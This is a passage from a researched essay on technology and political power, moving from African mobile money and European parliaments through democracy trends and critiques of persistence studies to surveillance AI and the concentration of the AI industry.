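Kenya had no law on mobile money when Safaricom, its largest phone company, launched M-Pesa in March 2007. The central bank let the service go ahead on condition that Safaricom kept customers' money in a trust at ordinary banks. The state had a financial reason to be permissive, since it owned 60% of Safaricom at the time and kept 35% after selling shares to the public in 2008.

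By June 2026 Kenya had 54 million mobile money accounts, more than one per person, and M-Pesa held 88.8% of them, according to Techweez's *Mobile Money Accounts Hit 54 Million as M-Pesa Holds 88.8% Share* (2026). M-Pesa's lead is shrinking slowly. Telecompaper's *Airtel Money Kenya plans new merchant tools to continue market share expansion* reports that the market share of Airtel, the main rival, rose from just over 3% to nearly 11% in under five years.

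Safaricom sets M-Pesa's fees, but others can challenge decisions about the service and the company. The central bank announced plans in September 2025 to lower transfer charges. In 2024, after protesters stormed parliament, the president withdrew a bill that would have raised the tax on those charges from 15% to 20%. In September 2026 the High Court ruled that a sale of Safaricom shares to Vodacom, a South African phone company, was unlawful.

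Nigeria's early rules let banks and independent payment companies issue mobile money but barred phone companies, which already had the customers and the shops selling airtime. Evans and Pirchio (2015), in *An Empirical Examination of Why Mobile Money Schemes Ignite*, counted 19 services in the country. Two years after the first opened, 7.5% of adults had registered, but only 0.3% of phone users were active. The central bank created a licence for phone companies' subsidiaries in 2018, and MTN and Airtel began offering accounts in 2022. By then, payment companies such as OPay and Moniepoint had built their own agent networks, and no single firm dominates as M-Pesa does in Kenya.

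Nigeria's central bank has great power over all these firms. In 2024 it stopped several of them from signing up new customers for about a month. In 2020 it obtained a court order to freeze the bank accounts of 20 people and organisations linked to protests against police brutality.

In Ethiopia, the state phone company, Ethio Telecom, launched its own payment service, Telebirr, in 2021. Safaricom won a licence to run a phone network there that year but had to wait until 2023 to offer M-Pesa. Telebirr had about 55 million registered users by mid-2025, in a country of roughly 130 million people. Some users had little choice, because in 2023 the government began requiring drivers to pay for fuel electronically, at first through Telebirr.

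The Ethiopian government therefore owns, taxes and supervises the largest service. Even before Telebirr opened, the government could use its control of networks to cut off a region. It cut phone and banking services in Tigray when war broke out there in November 2020, and much of the region stayed cut off for about two years.

Adoption figures alone are a poor guide to who has gained power. Telebirr has about as many accounts as Kenya's whole mobile money market, but the two have very different owners and operate under very different political systems.

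### Did the rules predict adoption?

A new mobile money service has to attract customers and agents at the same time, because agents earn commissions only if people use the service, and people use it only if they can find an agent. Phone companies start with an advantage because they already have subscribers and shops. Rules that put banks in charge take away much of that advantage.

Evans and Pirchio examined 22 developing countries, chosen to include roughly equal numbers of successes and failures. They judged that mobile money had grown explosively in 8 and failed in 8. In the other 6, growth was weak, or it was too early or there was too little information to judge. In the table, the row on political freedom uses Freedom House's ratings for 2010 for the same countries, and the other rows come from Evans and Pirchio.

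| | Explosive growth (8 countries) | Failure (8 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively light rules | 7 | 1 |
| Rated "free" for 2010 | 0 | 3 |
| Median income per person | $1,007 | $2,296 |
| Median agents per 10,000 adults | 27.6 | 2.7 |

If the rules had nothing to do with success, a split at least this favourable to light rules would occur by chance about once in 200 times. If political freedom had nothing to do with success, all three free countries (India, Indonesia and South Africa) would land among the failures about once in ten times. The successes included Rwanda and Zimbabwe, which Freedom House rated "not free". So political freedom did not help adoption in this sample, and the evidence that it hurt is weak. The free countries were also richer than most of the successes, and people with access to a bank have less need for mobile money.

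The result for light rules has a similar problem. Evans and Pirchio could not separate the effect of the rules from that of poor infrastructure, because governments in countries with few banks and bad roads may have been more willing to let phone companies offer mobile money. The two economists also judged both how well each service had done and how heavy the rules were. VoxDev's *Mobile Money*, a review of the research, cautions that the causes of success and failure are hard to establish.

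Ghana gives a cleaner comparison because its rules changed while it remained an electoral democracy. It first required banks to lead mobile money services, and Evans and Pirchio classed the growth of these services as weak. In 2015 the central bank let phone companies' subsidiaries issue mobile money themselves, and use then grew rapidly. Other things also changed in those years, including the spread of phones.

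Early results can mislead, as they did in Burkina Faso. It was one of the eight failures in 2015, and Evans and Pirchio had concluded that explosive growth comes quickly or not at all. Yet Storchi ranks the prevalence of mobile money there as "very high" in 2025, three years after the army took power.

### A larger study with an awkward result

Gutierrez and Singh (2013), in *What Regulatory Frameworks Are More Conducive to Mobile Banking?*, used a survey of about 37,000 people in 35 countries. They scored each country's laws at the end of 2010 from 0 to 6, with one point for each of these:

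- legal recognition of electronic signatures
- consumer protection
- rules that help customers move or pay between providers
- simpler identity checks for small accounts or low-risk customers
- permission for banks to use agents
- permission for companies other than banks to issue electronic money

Gutierrez and Singh then compared these scores with whether people had used a phone to send money, receive it or pay a bill. After they adjusted for income, education, age and other differences, each extra point was associated with a 3.1 percentage point increase in use, or 1.6 points among people without a bank account. People without bank accounts also used these services less where a few banks dominated the market. These results don't establish causes, as Gutierrez and Singh say, because a government may write detailed rules after a service has become popular. Their equation also includes no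 measure of democracy or press freedom.

The scores do not match the outcomes in the other study well. The five explosive successes that appear in both studies have an average score of 3.1, lower than the 4.4 average for the six shared failures. Mexico's services failed even though it had the highest score of all 35 countries, while services grew rapidly in Uganda, which scored only 2.33, and Bangladesh, which scored 1.

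One reason is that helpful laws raise a country's index score even if a single other rule shuts out the firms most likely to succeed. Nigeria scored 4.17 and let some non-bank companies issue mobile money, but it excluded phone companies. Uganda had few specific laws but let phone companies offer mobile money if they worked with a bank. The survey also counts people who use a phone to reach an ordinary bank account, so a country can do well on it even if mobile money doesn't reach people without bank accounts.

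A forecaster would have learned more from whether the largest phone company could run the service than from the quality of the country's laws or its openness. The pattern was similar in electricity, where ownership and regulation were usually better predictors of who controlled the industry than the form of government.

### Poverty and women's work in Kenya

The best evidence on how M-Pesa affected its users comes from Suri and Jack (2016), *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*. They surveyed 3,000 Kenyan households in 2008 and were still following 1,608 in 2014. They compared households that gained many M-Pesa agents within a kilometre between 2008 and 2010 with households that gained few. In those years, agents did not spread first to places that were already better off or growing faster, so differences between the two groups in 2014 should mostly reflect access to M-Pesa.

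M-Pesa lifted an estimated 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenya's total, out of extreme poverty and led an estimated 185,000 women to make business or retail their main occupation. The effects were largest in households headed by women, where extreme poverty was 9.2 percentage points lower with six more M-Pesa agents nearby. The extreme poverty rate across the whole sample was 43.3%. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the survey excluded Nairobi after 2011 and had lost 35% of the households elsewhere by 2014.

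These are gains in welfare, and the study did not measure political power. A woman with her own shop and savings may find it easier to stand up to her husband or a local official, or to give money to a candidate. She may also depend more on one company that can raise its fees and see her transactions. To find out which matters more, researchers could ask the same households about voting, local office and complaints to officials, then compare the answers of households that gained more agents with those that gained fewer.

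### When governments turned on the service

Later conflicts are more informative about power, because by then people relied on mobile money and governments had noticed how much passed through it.

EcoCash is a Zimbabwean mobile money service owned by Econet, a private phone company whose founder spent years in court in the 1990s to win a licence from a hostile government. No other service in Evans and Pirchio's study took off faster. It reached critical mass in two months, and after a year mobile money transactions were worth 22% of national income. The sector had no formal regulation during this period. By 2020 EcoCash had more than 90% of the market, and many people used it for everyday shopping because banknotes were scarce.

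The government blamed EcoCash for the fall of the Zimbabwean dollar, saying that currency dealers were using agents' accounts. On 26 June 2020 it announced that it was suspending all mobile money. The central bank soon let ordinary customers make small payments again, but in August it abolished agents' accounts, limited the size of transactions and ordered EcoCash to connect to a national system linking it with banks and rivals. EcoCash still operates, but Zimbabweans have since moved most of their spending to US dollars, so it is hard to tell how much lasting damage the restrictions did.

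Light regulation let EcoCash grow, but it also left few rules to protect the company once the government changed its mind. Gutierrez and Singh distinguished rules that let new firms in from rules that assure firms that the law will not change arbitrarily. Only the first kind was clearly associated with greater overall use of mobile money. Their survey dates from 2011, too early to show the harm that lacking the second kind could do.

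Uganda's government has both cut off its citizens' access to mobile money and taxed it. On election day in February 2016, the regulator ordered phone companies to block mobile money and social media. In July 2018 the government introduced a 1% tax on mobile money transactions, including receiving and withdrawing money. Users went back to cash, and the musician and opposition politician Bobi Wine led protesters through Kampala. Before the end of the year parliament cut the rate to 0.5% and limited the tax to withdrawals, and this smaller tax stayed in place. Someone who received 100,000 shillings and withdrew it could pay about 2,000 shillings under the original tax and 500 under the revised one.

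Ghana's levy caused a fight on the floor of parliament, where the two main parties had 137 seats each. The levy took effect in May 2022 at 1.5% of transfers above a daily allowance. It raised less than a tenth of what the government first forecast for that year, partly because people avoided it, and the government cut the rate to 1% in 2023. The opposition promised to abolish the levy, won the December 2024 election, and abolished it in April 2025.

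### Openness or market structure?

In these three conflicts, the more open governments retreated further. Ghana, the most open, dropped its tax completely, Uganda kept part of its tax, and Zimbabwe tightened its restrictions after the first few weeks. But Uganda retreated within months, while Ghanaians waited almost three years, so protest and a return to cash can work faster than an election. Zimbabwe's government was also defending its currency, so a fall in mobile money use would have suited it, whereas the other two governments needed people to keep using the service to tax it.

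Elections do not reliably prevent such taxes either. Storchi records new mobile money taxes in Cameroon, Mali and Senegal in 2025, the year Ghana repealed its levy. Cameroon's president had been in office since 1982 and the military ruled Mali, but Senegal had elected a new president the year before.

The structure of the phone and banking markets predicts adoption, and which company becomes dominant, better than national openness does. Openness seems more useful for predicting whether users can later undo what a government does to the service, although that rests on very few cases.

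Competition between companies cannot fully replace openness here. In a German city with several printers, any of them could publish what the council disliked, so an author refused by one could try another. Nigerians can choose among many payment companies, which helps them if one raises its fees. It helps much less if the central bank obtains an order to freeze their money, because the companies all need licences and have to obey.

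## Do trends add anything to starting levels, and how much can a few cases prove?

A forecast based on a trend would have failed badly for the American holding companies, which collapsed, but one failure doesn't show that trends are useless. To test whether trends help, researchers need scores for many places from at least two dates before a technology spread and one date afterwards. For printing, the best long record of this kind covers Europe's parliaments.

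### Parliaments before and after printing

*The Rise and Decline of European Parliaments, 1188-1789* (Van Zanden, Buringh and Bosker, 2010) counts how many years per century a parliament met in each of 32 countries and regions. An assembly qualifies only if it included representatives of towns as well as nobles and clergy. The average rose from 0.3 years in the 1100s to 36 in the 1500s, then fell to 24 in the 1700s. By then parliaments met almost every year in Britain, the Netherlands and Switzerland, but hardly ever in Portugal, France and most of Spain.

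In 23 of the 32 regions, parliaments met more often in the 1400s than in the 1300s. If trends last, these regions should have done better afterwards than the other nine:

| Change from the 1300s to the 1400s | Regions | Higher in the 1500s than in the 1400s | Higher in the 1700s than in the 1400s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 23 | 14 | 8 |
| Flat or falling | 9 | 6 | 4 |

The rising regions did slightly worse at both dates. The choice of endpoint matters more than the trend, because most of the rising regions were still gaining in the 1500s but had lost ground by the 1700s.

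This comparison is slightly biased against trends, because some rising regions were already near the top of the scale. A fairer test is whether the trend improves a forecast that already uses the level. Nearly all these regions had presses, so the equation for openness and technology reduces to a level term and a trend term. Fitted to the scores for the 1700s, it gives a level coefficient *b* of about 0.1 (standard error about 0.3) and a trend coefficient *g* of about 0.4 (standard error about 0.4). Neither differs clearly from zero, so a region's level and trend together predicted little over three centuries.

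This result depends heavily on Poland, whose score jumped from 20 in the 1300s to 90 in the 1400s, then fell to 5 and later to zero. Without Poland, *g* doubles to about 0.8 and comes close to the usual standard of statistical significance. Poland's score also depends on the definition used. The Atlantic trade study rated the country well because its nobles went on restraining the king. Poland scores near zero on the parliamentary index, presumably because the towns had lost their place in the assembly. The data cannot support a rule for or against trends when the treatment of one country can change the answer this much.

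The timing also makes the press's effect harder to isolate. The press appeared around 1450, so the score for the 1400s already includes fifty years of printing. And some of the later decline had causes that predate the press. In 1439–40, the king of France introduced a tax that needed no parliamentary approval, which gave him less reason to call the Estates General.

A long history may be more useful than either the latest level or the latest change. Van Zanden and colleagues compared their index with Polity's scores for later democracy. A country's total on the index over all the centuries had a correlation of 0.73 with its Polity score for 1820, compared with 0.56 for its index score from the 1700s alone. For 1910, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.32. For 1939, the 1700s score had the stronger correlation, at 0.51 compared with 0.36 for the total. Each comparison covers only 15 to 20 countries,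 so these differences could easily be due to chance.

### Regression to the mean

Part of any score is temporary. Between 1307 and 1508, English kings always called a parliament in the first year of a reign, but in years 15 to 22 they called one only about half the time. A century with many new kings would therefore get a high score even if Parliament had gained no lasting power, and the next century's score would probably be lower.

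If the average country scores 5 for openness and half of the variation in scores is temporary, a country that scores 9 will score 7 next time, on average, and one that scores 1 will score 3. This regression to the mean shrinks the gap between the two countries from eight points to four even if technology has no effect. A researcher with no comparison group could mistake the change for a levelling effect of technology.

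The parliaments show a similar pattern. The nine regions that scored at least 50 in the 1400s averaged 62 then and 40 in the 1700s, while the average for the other 23 rose from 15 to 18. Some of the fall was a real political change, because kings found other sources of money and stopped calling parliaments. We can't tell from the averages how much of the fall came from this change and how much came from scores that were temporarily high in the 1400s.

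Temporary changes also make trends misleading. Take the two countries that both score 6, one up from 4 and the other down from 8. With *g* at 0.5, the first would reach 7 and the second 5. But if each country's score just fluctuates around a steady level, the best estimate of that level is the average of its two scores, which is 5 for the first country and 7 for the second, so a forecaster should expect the rising country to fall back and the falling one to recover.

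If all changes were temporary, successive changes would have a correlation of −0.5, because an unusually high score creates a rise before it and a fall after it. An estimate of *g* mixes this effect with any real momentum. An estimate near zero could mean that trends carry no information, or that the two effects cancel out.

### Democracy before and after the internet

The internet began to spread while democracy was also spreading. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's latest annual report (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 73 countries that were becoming more democratic in 1992. In 2005, 27 were becoming more democratic and 12 more autocratic. By 2025, 18 were becoming more democratic and 44 more autocratic.

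V-Dem's index of liberal democracy runs from 0 to 1. The average country's score peaked at 0.41 in 2012 and has since fallen by 10%, back to its 1995 level. A study of the internet's effect on democracy would find that democracy had advanced if it covered 1995 to 2012, but no change if it covered 1995 to 2025. Weighted by population, the average peaked at 0.39 in 2003 and has since fallen by 30%, back to its 1978 level. The result therefore also depends on whether small countries count as much as large ones.

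We can't conclude that the internet first helped democracy and then harmed it, because nearly every country went online within a few decades, leaving no comparison group to show what would have happened otherwise. If the internet raised the average democracy score by 0.02 after 2012 while other causes lowered it by 0.06, the score would fall by 0.04, and the internet would look harmful even though it had helped.

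The number of democratising countries also began to fall after 1992, when hardly anyone was online. One likely reason is that many countries had already become democracies and had less room to improve. In V-Dem's data from 1900 onwards, two earlier waves of democratisation ended in reversals long before the internet. The studies that compared regions as they gained mobile coverage are better evidence of the internet's effect, though they measured confidence in government and votes rather than institutions.

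### Does backsliding predict more backsliding?

Some evidence suggests that democratic decline is hard to stop. Von Knebel cites Boese and colleagues (2021), who found that only a fifth of democracies that started becoming more autocratic avoided breakdown. Of the 44 countries V-Dem now lists as becoming more autocratic, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those no longer are.

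Neither figure shows what the trend adds to the level, because neither comes with a comparison to stable countries that were equally open. Suppose 40% of countries that have fallen from 8 to 6 break down within ten years. If 35% of countries that had always scored 6 also break down, the decline adds only five percentage points to the forecast. If only 10% do, it adds 30. Researchers would also have to check that both groups had similar incomes and neighbours.

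V-Dem's list makes declines look more persistent than they are. A country joins the list only after losing at least 0.1 on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, and it leaves if it recovers, as Mauritius and South Korea have done. The list is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to a country that has just had its first year of decline.

Reversals are common too. Of the 44 declining countries, 20 had recently become more democratic, and 10 of the 18 improving countries are recovering from a recent decline. Extending the earlier trend would have given the wrong prediction for all 30. Those 30 are about half of the 62 countries, but trends may not fail that often, because the count leaves out countries whose trends continued or levelled off. Measuring the failure rate would require following what happened after each of the 149 periods of democratisation that V-Dem identified between 1970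 and 2024.

Trends are also easier to see in hindsight. Croatia and Cambodia joined the list of declining countries only in the 2026 report, which dates the start of their declines to 2012 and 2015. The United States declined much faster. It had been a liberal democracy for more than 50 years, but its score fell by 0.218 between 2023 and 2025, a speed V-Dem compares with that of some military coups. A forecaster in 2023 would have found little warning in either the level or the slow trend.

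### A hundred cities are not a hundred tests

Printing, electrification, the internet and mobile money are only four technologies. Even if none of them had a consistent effect on politics, all four would appear to push it in the same direction one time in eight by chance. They also aren't fully independent, because the internet and mobile money use many of the same phone networks.

Historians also study these technologies because they are famous. Suppose 40 inventions spread across most of the world and 36 did not change politics. If researchers wrote only about the other four, political upheaval would look like the normal result of a new technology. A forecaster would then expect too much political change from the next one.

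Researchers can get many more cases by comparing cities or districts, but neighbours tend to resemble each other. When every pair of places has the same correlation *r*, the average of *n* places carries about as much information as this many independent ones:

*n / [1 + (n − 1)r]*

With 100 cities and a correlation of only 0.1, the answer is about nine.

*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Kelly 2019) examines how badly this affects "persistence" studies, which trace present differences between places to events in the distant past. Many report very high *t* statistics (an estimate divided by its standard error). A value beyond 2 in either direction should occur by chance only about 5% of the time.

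Kelly generated pairs of unrelated imaginary maps. On each map, nearby points had similar values, so the values formed something like hills and valleys. He then picked 200 places at random and tested whether their values on one map predicted their values on the other. When the similarity between places faded out over three-tenths of the map's width, nearly half of the tests gave a *t* statistic above 2, and a quarter gave one above 3, because the hills on one map often happened to line up with hills or valleys on the other. A researcher would have needed a threshold of 5.5 to keep false positives down to 5%.

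The problem is worse for real towns because they cluster together. When Kelly used the locations of interwar German towns in his simulation and let the similarity fade over about 300 kilometres, almost a quarter of the tests gave a *t* statistic above 5. The printing and radio studies both compared places in this part of Europe, although they used many controls that his simulation did not.

He then examined 27 published studies from four leading economics journals. In most of them, replacing the historical variable with random hills and valleys often explained the present better than the real history did. Only about a quarter of the results held up. He tested just one main result from each study, using a version without most of its controls, and he stressed that he was not trying to disprove any particular study.

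A later paper also titled *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) examined 30 studies, using results that included each study's full set of controls. Most of the studies had originally reported a chance of about one in a thousand or less of getting such a strong result by luck alone. Simple adjustments for geography, such as allowing for differences between north and south, made 11 of the results statistically insignificant. With a fuller correction, only two of the 30 remained significant at the usual 5% level, and two more at 10%.

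The estimates were also unstable. When Conley and Kelly divided the places in each study into a few large areas, two-thirds of the studies had at least one area where the relationship was reversed. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly adjusted 25 studies for broad geographical patterns, which typically cut the estimated effect by more than half.

Conley and Kelly name Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson's work on settler deaths and institutions as a notable example of this literature, so forecasters should be careful with the link between settler death rates and today's rule of law. Former colonies in the same region often had similar diseases, colonisers and later histories.

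### How defenders can reply

Conley and Kelly accept that a result that is no longer statistically significant may still be true. They think history could matter as much as persistence researchers believe or as little as most historians suspect, and that the available data are not enough to tell which.

Defenders can also argue that the corrections remove real effects. Suppose the north of a country had strong medieval assemblies, the south had none, and northern towns now score three points higher for openness than southern ones. If the assemblies caused that gap, a researcher who adjusts for differences between north and south will remove the effect they are looking for.

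Kelly's critique still applies here, because climate, trade or religion could produce the same map. Adding more towns does not solve this, because there is still only one north and one south to compare. To find out whether the assemblies mattered, it would be better to compare towns on either side of an old border, or to look for documents that show how the assemblies influenced later politics. The critique is much weaker against documentary evidence, such as the records of merchants who funded Parliament's side in the English Civil War, because that evidence does not depend on a correlation across a map.

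The choice of correction is also open to dispute. Kelly reports in *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise* that standard corrections give markedly different estimates. A study that fails under one correction deserves less confidence, but readers should see how it does under the others before dismissing it.

### Scores that come from hindsight

Correcting for geography cannot fix a biased openness score. Suppose two countries both had a true openness of 5 in 1500 and later reached 8 and 2. Historians who know these outcomes might notice early signs of liberty more readily in the first country and early signs of tyranny more readily in the second, and so score their openness in 1500 as 6 and 4. Earlier openness would then seem to predict later openness, but only because the historians' knowledge of the outcomes had influenced the earlier scores.

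Counting meetings leaves less room for this than judging how constrained a king was. But in *The rise and decline of European parliaments, 1188–1789*, the published version of the parliament study, van Zanden, Buringh and Bosker say they had detailed yearly records for only some countries, such as England, Portugal and Sweden, and had to estimate the number of meetings in others from written histories. Meetings are also an imperfect measure of power. Henry VIII was a strong king, but he kept a parliament going from 1529 to 1536 because he needed its support for his break with the Catholic Church.

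V-Dem relies on thousands of experts and recalculates its scores for all past years whenever it updates the data. This corrects mistakes, but it also lets people who know what happened later influence the score for a year such as 1995. To test a forecasting method fairly, researchers should use the scores that were available when the forecast would have been made.

### Which findings rest on chance variation?

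The most convincing studies found something close to an accident that gave a technology, or more competition in it, to some places before others:

| Finding | Source of chance variation |
|---|---|
| A press made a city more likely to become Protestant | Distance from Mainz |
| Competition changed what German printers published | Printers' deaths |
| Electricity increased strikes in Sweden | The route of a power line |
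| Radio first slowed and then helped the growth of the Nazi vote | Hills between towns and transmitters |
| Mobile internet reduced approval of governments | Lightning |

Kelly's criticism applies more strongly to distance from Mainz than to printers' deaths. Distance from Mainz changes smoothly across the map, as do many other things that could have affected religion. A printer could die in one city but not in the next, so these deaths are less likely to correlate with some other regional difference.

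Other findings rest on comparison alone, including the contrast between the Ottoman Empire and Western Europe, the link between old parliaments and later democracy, the wider electricity supply in democracies, the lack of a clear link between internet use and democratisation in autocracies, and the success of mobile money under light rules. Researchers adjusted some of these comparisons for income and other differences, but they could adjust only for what they had measured.

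Even the studies in the table cannot prove that political openness caused a technology's effect to differ between settings. Accidents, such as lightning that affected where companies built mobile networks or the chance deaths of printers, can help to identify what a technology did in a particular setting. But chance did not decide which governments censored the internet, or which German cities were free and which were under a lord. Open and closed places also differ in wealth, religion and much else, and any of these could explain the different effects. The Atlantic trade study has the same weakness. The choice between amplification and levelling therefore still depends mostly on ordinary comparisons.

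### A dataset that could test trends

A better test would start with a list of technologies chosen by a fixed rule, such as every invention that reached a tenth of the world's countries within fifty years. The list would include dull technologies, and each technology's history would include rulers' attempts to block it. Researchers would score every country twice before each technology became available anywhere, to measure the country's starting level and trend, and again at fixed intervals afterwards, such as 25 and 50 years. They would separately score who owned the technology and how many firms competed to supply it.

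The people assigning the early scores would work from documents of the time, with names removed where possible, and would not see the later scores. V-Dem's data go back to 1789 and cover 202 countries and territories, so researchers could already attempt much of this for the telegraph, electricity, radio, television and the internet, although V-Dem's scores are not free of hindsight.

How much such a dataset could prove would depend on the number of independent cases. Suppose trends correctly predict whether a country will become more open or more closed in 75% of cases. Researchers would need about 30 independent cases to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from coin-tossing at the usual 5% significance level. If trends were right only 60% of the time, researchers would need almost 200. Countries often democratise in waves, so a hundred countries in one decade might supply only a handful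 of independent cases.

Researchers could then build two forecasting models, one using the level alone and one using the level and the trend. They would fit both models to all the technologies except one, forecast what happened after the one left out, and repeat this until each technology had been left out once. If adding the trend did not reduce the forecast errors, forecasters could ignore it.

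## Where power over AI is going so far

Researchers will have to wait decades to score countries 25 and 50 years after AI became available. The evidence so far covers little more than ten years and mostly concerns narrow systems such as facial recognition, which can pick a wanted person out of a crowd but cannot do the job of a soldier or an official.

### How unrest led Chinese police to buy AI

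The best early evidence on how AI affects the balance of power between citizens and rulers comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether local governments bought facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it reduced unrest. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts and identified 7,837 Chinese companies that made facial recognition software. Police and other security agencies had awarded AI companies 28,023 contracts.

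When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and the countryside around it) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies bought about 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest. But a fast-growing city might have both more unrest and more money for technology, so the economists used weather as an instrument, much as Guriev and colleagues used lightning. A storm can prevent a protest only on a day when people might otherwise have held one, so the economists combined 18 weather measures with whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China that day. This raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38.

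The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police forces hired fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits were desk officers. This is a small example of a government needing fewer people to keep control, but the police still needed staff to act on what the software found.

Police bought AI where unrest was common, so Beraja and colleagues tested whether it reduced unrest by comparing how strongly places reacted to weather that usually goes with unrest. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, one standard deviation more of such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, unrest rose by only 0.69, about a quarter less. Larger stocks of both AI and cameras cut the effect by more than half, but cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI bought by public hospitals, schools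 and banks, so a general enthusiasm for technology in well-run places probably does not explain the result.

Unlike the weather, the amount of AI in each prefecture was not random, and a police force that bought a lot of software may also have recruited more informers. The estimate is also imprecise, and in some versions it is not statistically significant at the usual level. Unrest averaged 2.4 events per prefecture each quarter, with a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few prefectures with a lot of unrest could have a large influence on the result. Police with better software might also have become better at keeping unrest out of the news, although the economists found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of event.

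The purchases also helped the suppliers. In the two years after its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of these were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting. Companies that won contracts from other public bodies in the same places gained less, perhaps because they did not get police data.

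This resembles Acemoglu's loop, in which people in power use that power to keep it. China was politically closed before it had facial recognition and still is, so the result is consistent with existing institutions persisting, partly with the help of AI. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. All the prefectures in the study have the same national government, so it cannot show whether AI would have had a different effect in a more open country.

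### Surveillance AI in open and closed countries

The same economists compared countries in a companion study. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international deals for AI that can be used in surveillance between 2008 and 2021. They classed countries with a Polity score below 7 as autocracies or weak democracies. These are the average numbers of deals per importing country among the 100 largest economies:

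| | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought about twice as much surveillance AI in total as less democratic countries did. Beraja and colleagues describe less democratic countries as "more likely" to import it relative to other advanced technology. After adjusting for distance and the size of each economy, a less democratic country was 3.8 percentage points less likely than a mature democracy to buy other advanced technology from any given exporter, but only about half a point less likely to buy surveillance AI. China, however, was about 22 points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a less democratic country than to a mature democracy, while American exporters showed no clear preference.

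In less democratic countries, a one-standard-deviation increase in unrest also raised the chance of buying surveillance AI from China in the same year by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the adjustments. The economists found no such increase in mature democracies.

Between 2005–07 and about 2020, elections became less free and fair in the less democratic countries that bought more Chinese AI in years of high unrest. Mature democracies that did the same showed no clear decline. Amplification predicts this pattern, but the economists warn that the imports may not have caused the decline. A president who plans to jail his opponents may buy cameras and rig the next election as part of the same plan. These governments also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest.

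Later regime changes are weaker evidence. Only 1 of the 21 less democratic countries that imported a lot of Chinese AI during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported little. If the imports were unrelated to democratisation, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in nine.

Other research casts doubt on the idea that China is exporting its political system. Akın Ünver and Arhan Ertan found no clear link between importing AI from either China or the United States and becoming less democratic, according to a summary in *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* (Cupać, Schopmans and Tuncer-Ebetürk, 2024). Income was a better predictor of whose technology a country chose, because poorer countries preferred the cheaper Chinese products. Beraja and colleagues also found that less democratic countries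 that bought American AI during unrest had a similar decline in their elections, though the estimate is less precise. The buyer's aims may therefore matter more than the seller's identity. Turkey's government, for example, used border technology partly funded by the European Union against its political opponents.

Some widely used figures also look worse than they are. Cupać and colleagues cite a 2021 count by Kynge and colleagues, in which 41 of the 64 countries that used Chinese "safe city" systems were "not free" or "partly free" by Freedom House's ratings. That is 64%, compared with about 58% of all countries that year.

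Chu, Chang and Lin (2025) found in *Why does AI hinder democratization?* that AI and other information and communication technology had together hindered democracy in many countries over the previous decade. They think rulers gain more than civil society because they can combine the technology with administrative data that only governments hold. That is a plausible reason for *c* to be negative in the equation for openness and technology. But because the study combines AI with older technology, it is hard to tell how much AI contributed, and democracy was also declining in those years for other reasons.

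General-purpose language models could make surveillance available to governments with little money and no AI industry. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned after their users asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The users also had it write promotional material about sending the tool's findings to Chinese embassies and to agents monitoring protests abroad. This shows that people have tried to use language models for repression, but not how much the models helped.

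Open countries have begun to restrict surveillance AI. According to the Lowy Institute, the European Union has banned nearly all real-time facial recognition in public spaces since February 2025, while most of the Asia-Pacific region has few rules. If open countries limit surveillance AI and closed countries keep buying it, its effects will differ more between them. Amplification is therefore the best provisional description of how AI affects power between citizens and rulers, although nearly all the evidence comes from comparisons in which governments chose to buy it.

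### How concentrated is the industry?

Three American companies make the most capable AI models that the public can use. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's newest model third, behind one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Nagar and Eaves (2026) report in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* that the United States and China have more than 80% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. China's main chip supplier, Huawei, makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, according to the research group Epoch AI.

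When a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable hardware can run it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. These comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the actual lag may be longer.

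A short delay can mean a large difference in ability. At the rate of progress that METR measured, a model three months behind could handle tasks of about 15 hours when the leader could handle 27. Once the leader's task length doubled again, the gap would grow from 12 hours to 24 with the same three-month delay.

Open weights also reduce companies' control over how people use AI. OpenAI was able to ban the accounts that were helping to monitor protesters, but nobody can ban a user who runs a downloaded model on a private computer, whether that user is a dissident or a secret police force. Running thousands of copies at once still requires a data centre, so an open model does not give a small group the same power as a large company or a government.

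Only a few companies lead in AI, mainly because training and running the best models takes so much computing power. The leaders are few in both the United States and China, which suggests that the technology itself favors concentration, much as it made electricity networks hard to challenge. Open weights partly offset this tendency. But we can't tell from one snapshot of the industry whether concentration is rising.

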